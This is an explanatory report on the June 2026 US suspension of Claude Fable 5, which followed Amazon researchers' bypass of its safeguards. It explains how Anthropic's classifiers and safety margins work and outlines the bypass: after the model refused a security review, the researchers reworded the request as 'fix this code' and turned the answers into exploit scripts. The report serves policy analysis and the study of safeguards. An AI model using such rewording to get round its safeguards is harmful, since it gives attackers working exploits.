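# Suspending access to a deployed AI model when other models can do the same thing

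## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026?

Suspending an AI model means temporarily removing access to a model that people already use. A developer can choose to do this, or a government can compel it. One ground for suspension is a misuse finding, which is evidence that someone can get the model to help with a harmful task, even if no one has been harmed. The decision is harder when other models can do the same task, because an attacker may switch to one of them, while people who used the suspended model for ordinary work lose access to it.

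On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US Department of Commerce restricted access to it and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for every user. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's protections, but Anthropic replied that weaker models and competitors' models gave the same results. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

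### One model in two versions

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, write and correct computer code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are "two configurations" of the same model, according to the technical document that accompanied the release (Anthropic, 2026). They differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave that version only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use such models to find and repair flaws in important software.

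Anthropic split the release because of the underlying model's hacking ability. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break in or do damage) better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In April it had given the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at that point considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. In June, less than three months later, it decided that its new safeguards were good enough. The model had not become weaker. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the new safeguards, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed in effect as well as Mythos 5. The case for a public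 release therefore depended on the safeguards, so a report of a way around them was bound to worry officials more than the same report about a weaker model.

Many of the requests that the safeguards have to judge are dual use, meaning that they can serve a good purpose or a bad one. A program's owner may ask a model to find its flaws in order to fix them, and an attacker may make the same request in order to exploit them. Anthropic is concerned with uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools and information otherwise available.

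The main safeguard in Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. A classifier also checks for distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. As further safeguards, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for patterns of misuse.

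Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and Anthropic tuned these to err on the side of blocking. It describes requests as falling on a scale from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to block harmful and ambiguous requests, and deliberately included some that are probably harmless as a safety margin. It made this margin much wider in Fable 5 than in any earlier release, knowing that more users would have reasonable requests refused.

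A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifier but reach only into the safety margin, where little of the model's output could hurt anyone. If the margin is wide, someone can defeat the safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous.

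Before the release, participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one within a brief initial period. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could catch them. Anthropic had therefore told the public to expect some jailbreaks, and the argument in June was about how serious this one was.

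Anthropic was able to switch the models off because users never receive the weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. People who use Fable 5 send requests over the internet and get answers back. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its developer cannot recall it, even if a government orders it to.

### From Amazon's finding to the order

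Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its cloud division, AWS (2026), had announced on 9 June that Fable 5 was available to all its customers. That week, Amazon's researchers were stress-testing the model. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

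*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials what his team had found, during a call arranged earlier on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. Two people familiar with Amazon said that he also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies, and not only Fable 5.

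It is unclear whether Amazon acted unprompted. Nolan cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed source, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which did not name them.

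Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying and failing to get Anthropic to pull the model. Politico reported, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, that the effort lasted around 24 hours and involved Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source on Anthropic's side instead said that the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, had 90 minutes to take both models down, and was told nothing about the "national security threat" beyond that phrase. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government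 about the planned release several times and had met no objection.

These accounts may overlap more than they seem to, since hours of persuasion could have come before an ultimatum. They conflict on whether officials told Anthropic about a specific problem that it could have fixed in the time available. Sacks, who spoke for one side, is the only one of these witnesses who spoke under his own name.

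Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter treated access by a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", as though Anthropic had shipped the technology to that person's home country. Several lawyers dispute this interpretation.

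Under the order, American citizens and lawful residents could have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone to comply with the government's order, while its other models stayed available. The company publicly objected to the suspension that evening.

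### The eighteen days

By Sunday 14 June senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks. Two days later the talks had ended with the controls still in force, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists say no developer knows how to build. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal to restore access and set up a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

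The first relaxation came on Friday 26 June and applied to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named entities and their foreign employees, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use the model. Restricting who may use a model is a safeguard, as classifiers are, and officials apparently trusted a list of known organisations sooner than they trusted classifiers on a public model.

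On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, while Anthropic negotiated over access for its other partners.

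Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms in everyday programming. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong. The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension, but Anthropic did not publish the Center's results with its statement.

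### What each side maintains

Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models, since other models reproduced the results in its own tests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process, which it says the directive did not follow.

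The administration maintained that the bypass did unlock dangerous capabilities. An official told Axios that other models do not count as national security threats because they fall below the capability level set by Mythos, so officials were worried about the strength of the model behind the failed safeguards. Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. They described the controls as a last resort, and one source familiar with the government's thinking said a fast fix or a voluntary pause would have prevented the episode.

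Amazon's report may have triggered the June order without being its only cause. The administration and Anthropic had been at odds for months. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute affected the June order. The two sides had also quarrelled over Mythos. Anthropic had obtained approval for a list of 111 trusted organisations and later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, also report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the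 government wanted a restriction before it had a jailbreak to cite as the reason.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The suspicion remains unconfirmed and its basis unknown, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their conversations. If the suspicion were correct, it would change the case, because the argument that other models give the same results applies to what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5, not to a hostile group having access to Mythos without its safeguards.

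### What has not come out

Amazon has not published its report, and the government has not published an assessment of it. Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter and printed it on 16 June. The letter cites a rule on military-intelligence uses but does not explain which of those uses the models enabled, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. When members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June, they had to rely on "publicly available accounts" of what it had done, according to Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

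Later disclosures have revealed some of the procedure behind the order but no technical details. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). In the autumn, Anthropic listed the episode in the prospectus for its planned IPO and warned investors that similar measures could recur, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. In a letter of 15 October to the governor of California, the company proposed letting officials ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

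One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, has read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Her judgement carries weight because she works in the field, but Anthropic showed her the report, and she later signed an open letter from security professionals asking for the controls to be lifted.

Everyone else depends on summaries by interested parties, and Anthropic's summary changed. On 12 June it described a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it also mentioned code that demonstrated an exploit. Haste may explain the omission, since the first statement went out within hours of the order, and Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Still, readers of the first statement would not have known about the code, which goes further than naming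 a flaw by showing how to use it.

Nobody outside the dispute can yet settle how dangerous the finding was. If Anthropic is right that anyone could have got the same results from models that stayed on the market, was the government wrong to make the company withdraw this one? And how much should the abilities of other models count in deciding whether to release or suspend a model?

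## How can one tell whether another model produces the same result?

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker and rival models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The claim that "other models can do it" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

- Same output: another model has produced the same flaw report, or the same exploit code, at least once.
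- Same success rate: it does so as often over many attempts.
- Same cost and skill: a person needs no more money, time or expertise to get the result from it.
- Same range: it matches the suspended model on the other tasks an attacker would need, as well as on the one in question.
- Same availability: the public can get the result from it as its developer offers it, with its safeguards on.

Whether another model produces the same result depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants to break into one machine through one known flaw needs only a single output. A gang that scans thousands of companies needs a model that succeeds often and cheaply and can continue the attack after breaking in. Neither gains anything from a model that can help but refuses.

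### What Anthropic's tests support

After the order, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It says "many less capable models" identified the same vulnerabilities, and it names three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It says every model it tested also reproduced the one exploit demonstration, and it names eight: those three, GPT-5.4, and four older or smaller Claude models, down to Haiku 4.5.

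If Anthropic reported its tests accurately, they show that other models can produce the same output, but not that they succeed as often. "Could produce" is true of a model that succeeded once in fifty attempts, and Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model made. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic also did not publish how many prompts and manual steps each model needed, or whether it tested the rival models with their safeguards on. The tests therefore also leave open how the models compare on cost, required skill and availability.

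The success of all eight models also suggests that the exploit was easy. Because every model passed, the test doesn't show which are more capable or how they would do on a harder exploit.

Anthropic had a stake in the result of its test because a flagship product was off the market. Amazon and the government had the same report and could have run the same comparison, but neither has published one. Anthropic showed the report to Moussouris, who wrote the only account of it from outside the dispute. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned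 the answers into scripts that test the repairs.

A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the original flaw. That may be why Moussouris describes a test, while Anthropic describes a demonstration of an exploit. The administration's side used stronger language. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico report that a series of prompts drew out information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. All three descriptions could fit the same event.

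Moussouris's account makes Anthropic's result more plausible, because finding and fixing known flaws is ordinary work for a coding model, but she does not claim to have repeated the tests on rival models. Her statement that many foreign and open-weight systems will match Fable and Mythos "within months" is a forecast about their general ability. The dozens of security professionals behind the open letter wrote that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could all reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris says that her fellow signatories had not read the report, so their claim must rest on their general experience with these models or on other people's descriptions. CyberScoop also mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 that week, which Anthropic's published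 comparison does not address because it covers only Amazon's technique.

The choice of test material also affects the comparison. A catalogued vulnerability has a public description and often a public fix, and a model may have been trained on both. Planted flaws avoid that problem, but whoever plants a flaw also decides how hard it is to spot. In both cases, the researchers gave the models code already known to be faulty.

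### How much depends on showing the model where to look

Security researchers had argued about that last point since April, when Anthropic published several flaws that Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. Anthropic wrote that it wanted selected partners to secure important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". Within days, others claimed that much of the capability was already available.

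In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on Mythos Preview's published discoveries. Fort founded AISLE, a company that runs its own bug-finding system on models from several developers. He isolated the faulty function, explained its context and asked each model to assess it. All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used as its main showcase.

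The same models had mixed results on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the actual fix. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. If Fort had tested only the FreeBSD flaw, he would have found, as Anthropic did, that every model succeeded, and he would have missed large differences between them.

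The small models also differed from Mythos Preview in exploitation. The FreeBSD attack needs more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw lets through about 304 at a time. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort gave them the problem. Several suggested other approaches, which he did not test.

Critics replied that Fort had done the hard part himself. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the cheap models succeeded when someone told them which code to read and hinted at what was wrong with it. Fort partly agrees and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search, but he adds that a well-designed scanning system narrows the search in the same way before querying the model.

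Tests with less help gave mixed results. For *Needles and haystacks*, the code-scanning company Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, a whole file and asked each of them eight times to find the vulnerability. No model produced a fully correct report of the OpenBSD flaw. The closest, Qwen 3.6-plus, named the right function all eight times but made it the main finding only once. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used a standard workflow that divided the code into chunks for review, and Opus 4.6 found the same flaw in all three runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The two companies may have graded answers differently, but the change in set-up probably explains much of Opus 4.6's improvement.

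Two other groups say that the search can be automated. Theori's *You Don't Need Mythos*, a white paper for the company's scanning product, claims that a standard scan of the same codebases found every flaw Anthropic had highlighted and twelve that nobody had reported. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, attributes such discoveries to the harness, the software that directs a model through a long task, and describes replicating them with commercial models. If they are right, the objection about isolating the code is weaker, because an attacker can build or buy a harness that isolates it, though the objection still applies to anyone who has only the model. However, most of these testers have a harness of their own to promote.

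The small number of runs is another weakness. Fort later repeated his FreeBSD test three times per model, and Vidoc also used three runs. If a model succeeds in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate below 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

### Why false reports change the cost

Fort added the repeat runs after a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. He tested six models three times each on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-120b judged it safe every time, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 wrongly reported a flaw in every run. All six had found the real flaw in every run on the original code, so they would have scored the same on a test that used only faulty code.

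To see how this affects the cost, suppose a program has 1,000 files, 10 of which contain a serious flaw, and having an expert check each report costs $50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of scanning 1,000 files | $1,000 | $100 |
| Real flaws found, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False reports | 10 | 200 |
| Cost of checking every report at $50 | $950 | $10,300 |
| Total cost | $1,950 | $10,400 |
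| Cost per true finding | $217 | $1,733 |

Both models can find these flaws, and a demonstration on a single faulty file might well show no difference between them. But Model B costs eight times as much as Model A once checking the findings is included, even though its scans alone are far cheaper, at $17 per true finding against $111.

The order reverses again when checking a report costs less than about $3, and Model B becomes the better buy. An attacker who can automatically try each suspected flaw on a copy of the software may have costs that low, but a volunteer who maintains free software and has to read every report does not. Two models can therefore be equivalent for one user and very different for another.

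Stronger models also seem to have an advantage in checking whether a flaw is real. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes Mythos Preview's lower rate of false reports partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI is less sure that the model finds more flaws for the same money. In May, serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited free software project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

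Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, remarks that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding from the user. Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps with Fable 5 itself. A fair comparison would therefore count the steps for each model, but nobody has published such a count.

### Whether the match extends to a whole attack

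The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far models get through longer attacks. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, which averaged 16 steps.

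GPT-5.5 then finished the simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was generally available, and Schneier cited AISI's evaluation as evidence that the two models were comparable. Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. Within a few weeks, the results had shifted from near equality to what looked like a clear lead for Mythos Preview, partly because Anthropic had changed the model while keeping its name.

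Even that lead is uncertain, because two equally good models that finished nine of twenty attempts between them would split those successes six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. Results from larger collections of tasks are less noisy and also favor Mythos Preview, as AISI's simulations did. On *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

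Epoch AI also lists figures that Anthropic published for CyScenarioBench, a set of tasks that require a complete attack. Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs and Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%. Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's own numbers therefore support the claim that the models produce the same output on those tasks, but contradict the claim that they have the same range of abilities. Osmani's *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* describes a similar case in coding, in which Fable 5 fixed a bug that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed, though this is one engineer's anecdote.

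AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how well any of them would attack a well-defended company.

### What the public can get with safeguards on

Fable 5 is harder to compare with other models because Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests sent to Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent testers could not measure Fable 5 properly for this reason. One tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all the test questions on biology and cybersecurity.

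Someone comparing Fable 5 with a rival needs results for each model both with its safeguards working and after an attempt to bypass them. Anthropic compared Fable 5 after a bypass with other models, but did not specify whether their safeguards had also been bypassed. If GPT-5.5 answered the same request without a bypass, the case for equivalence is stronger than Anthropic made it. If testers had to jailbreak GPT-5.5 as well, the comparison also depends on which jailbreak is harder.

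Open-weight models satisfy the availability claim most easily, since users can strip out their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates their lag. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June, the same month as Fable 5. It performed like Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks and like Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the simulated attack. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, since the testers simply asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks.

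On tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. An attacker with an easy task could therefore get the same result for less money and with no safeguards to defeat. On a long attack, GLM-5.2 would have performed close to the best model of the previous November. AISI says its tests probably underrate open-weight models slightly, and it declines to predict whether these models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

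The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint test of Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. It helped with exploits without refusing.

### What a convincing test would publish

Each of the five claims needs its own evidence.

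| Claim | What the tester would publish |
|---|---|
| Same output | The code, the exact prompts, the full answers, and the version and date of each model |
| Same success rate | Attempts and successes for each model, on faulty and on repaired code |
| Same cost and skill | Spending per attempt, the harness, every manual step, and the experience of the person who took it |
| Same range | Results on harder tasks that some models fail, from searching a whole codebase to completing an attack |
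| Same availability | Results with each model's safeguards on, and the effort needed to get round them |

Some of the flaws should be new and unpublished, so that no model can have seen them in training. The tester should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, because failing to find a difference in ten runs is not evidence that none exists. Suppose a rival counts as equivalent if its success rate is at most 10 percentage points lower. If both models really succeed 90% of the time, about 110 attempts with each would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence at the conventional 5% error level. Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $15 per task, and at that price the test would cost less than $2,000 per model, plus staff time.

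Ideally the tester would have no stake in the result. That favours AISI over the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the expertise but answers to the department behind the June order.

Publishing the prompts could give attackers a jailbreak. Fort published his full transcripts, but his prompts did not bypass any safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic says that its new classifier almost always blocks Amazon's technique, and that the technique only ever unlocked routine defensive work. If so, an attacker would learn little from it. If officials disagree, an independent tester could keep the prompts private and still publish the number of attempts, successes and false reports for each model.

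## What does withdrawing one model prevent, and what does it cost?

Even if an independent tester found that GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 on every task in Amazon's report, it would still be unclear whether the suspension did any good. Some attackers might have given up when Fable 5 disappeared, while others might have switched to GPT-5.5 and done what they had planned. Programmers and security teams also lost a tool they were using for legitimate work. Judging the suspension requires estimating both how much harm it prevented and how much it hurt legitimate users.

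In AI policy, the harm side of the estimate is called marginal risk, the expected harm that a model adds to what would happen without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method for assessing what an open-weight model adds to the danger from closed models and from older tools such as web search. Several of the same researchers had already recommended this approach in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet, and an analyst who tests only the model will overstate what it adds.

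The method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the model adds, estimates how easily new defences could deal with that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

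The paper also applied the method to automated bug-finding and concluded that open-weight models added little risk, because attackers already had good tools for it. That conclusion is out of date because models have improved so much since early 2024. But it relied on an assumption that still matters, that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders too.

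The framework's authors call it an incomplete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or count what people lose when a developer holds a model back. Deciding whether to suspend access to a model requires both assessments.

### The calculation

When a model is suspended, some of the people who would have misused it during the suspension switch to the next best tool, and the rest give up. The suspension prevents all the harm that those who give up would have done with the model, but for those who switch, it prevents only the difference between that harm and the harm they do with the other tool.

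*Harm prevented = switchers × (harm with the model − harm with the next best tool) + quitters × harm with the model*

The loss to legitimate users can be calculated the same way, using benefits instead of harms. The suspension does more good than damage if the harm it prevents is larger than the benefit users lose.

Here is an example with invented numbers. During the suspension, 100 people would each have used the model to do $10,000 of harm, and another 100,000 would each have got $30 of value from it. These 100,000 all switch to a tool that gives them $27 of value, so they lose $3 each, or $300,000 in total. The three columns differ only in how good a substitute the misusers have.

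| | Perfect substitute | Weaker substitute | Equal but harder to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers who switch | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Misusers who give up | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Harm each switcher still does | $10,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm prevented | $0 | $460,000 | $400,000 |
| Benefit lost | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Net effect of the suspension | −$300,000 | +$160,000 | +$100,000 |

Anthropic's argument places Fable 5 in the first column. If the argument is right, the suspension prevented nothing, and legitimate users lost access to the model. But testing the two models might not distinguish the first column from the third, because in both cases the substitute can do everything the suspended model can. The columns differ in how many people would take the trouble to use the substitute.

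The third column also depends on who gives up. In the table, every misuser does the same harm, but the people who give up are likely to be the least skilled and to do the least harm. Suppose the 40 who give up would have done $1,000 of harm each and the other 60 would have done $16,000 each. The total is still $1 million, but the suspension now prevents only $40,000 of it and does more damage than good.

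A finding that a model can be misused provides almost none of the numbers needed to estimate the effects of withdrawing it. Amazon's researchers showed that someone could get Fable 5 to produce an exploit, but did not measure how many people would try, what they would do with the exploit, or where they would go if the model were unavailable. The best evidence on those questions comes from other markets where a harmful product was removed but its substitutes remained available.

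### What people do when a tool disappears

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription costs $10 to $20 and takes almost no skill to use. Many of the victims are people playing online games. Police have repeatedly closed booters, and researchers have measured the effects.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks by running decoy machines that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. It used almost three years of weekly totals to model how many attacks to expect, given the long-term trend and the season, and looked for periods when the real number fell well below that. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger police operation, using four sets of attack data and records of visits to the seized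 sites. The last column below multiplies each fall by its duration to show how many weeks' worth of attacks the action may have prevented.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
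| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks | At most 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | About 0 |

The longest-lasting effect came when the owner of HackForums, a discussion site, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The booters could still operate, but attacks fell by 30%, presumably because customers had trouble finding a service that worked. This resembles the third column of the invented example and suggests that inconvenience alone can stop a good deal of low-skilled misuse for a while.

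Vu and colleagues found something similar in 2022. More than half of the 48 services that police took down came back, typically within a day and under nearly the same name, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still returned to their earlier level within about six weeks, probably because customers had moved to new booters or other methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, so at least some customers already knew of alternatives.

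These figures probably overstate the effect of the closures. Collier and colleagues found the falls first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a chance dip for the result of a police action. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, when two of the operations took place, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The fall after the Webstresser seizure does suggest a real effect, though, because it was clear in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, where customers had less to fear from European police.

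The closest parallel to the suspension of Fable 5 is the Webstresser seizure, since in both cases one large supplier left the market and its rivals stayed. The fall that followed the seizure was the smallest of the four measured. Fable 5's users probably found a replacement more easily than Webstresser's customers, who had to find another illegal service and may have worried about arrest, because GPT-5.5 was well known and anyone could legally buy it. The booter evidence therefore suggests that suspending one well-known AI model among several would deter casual misusers for days or weeks at most.

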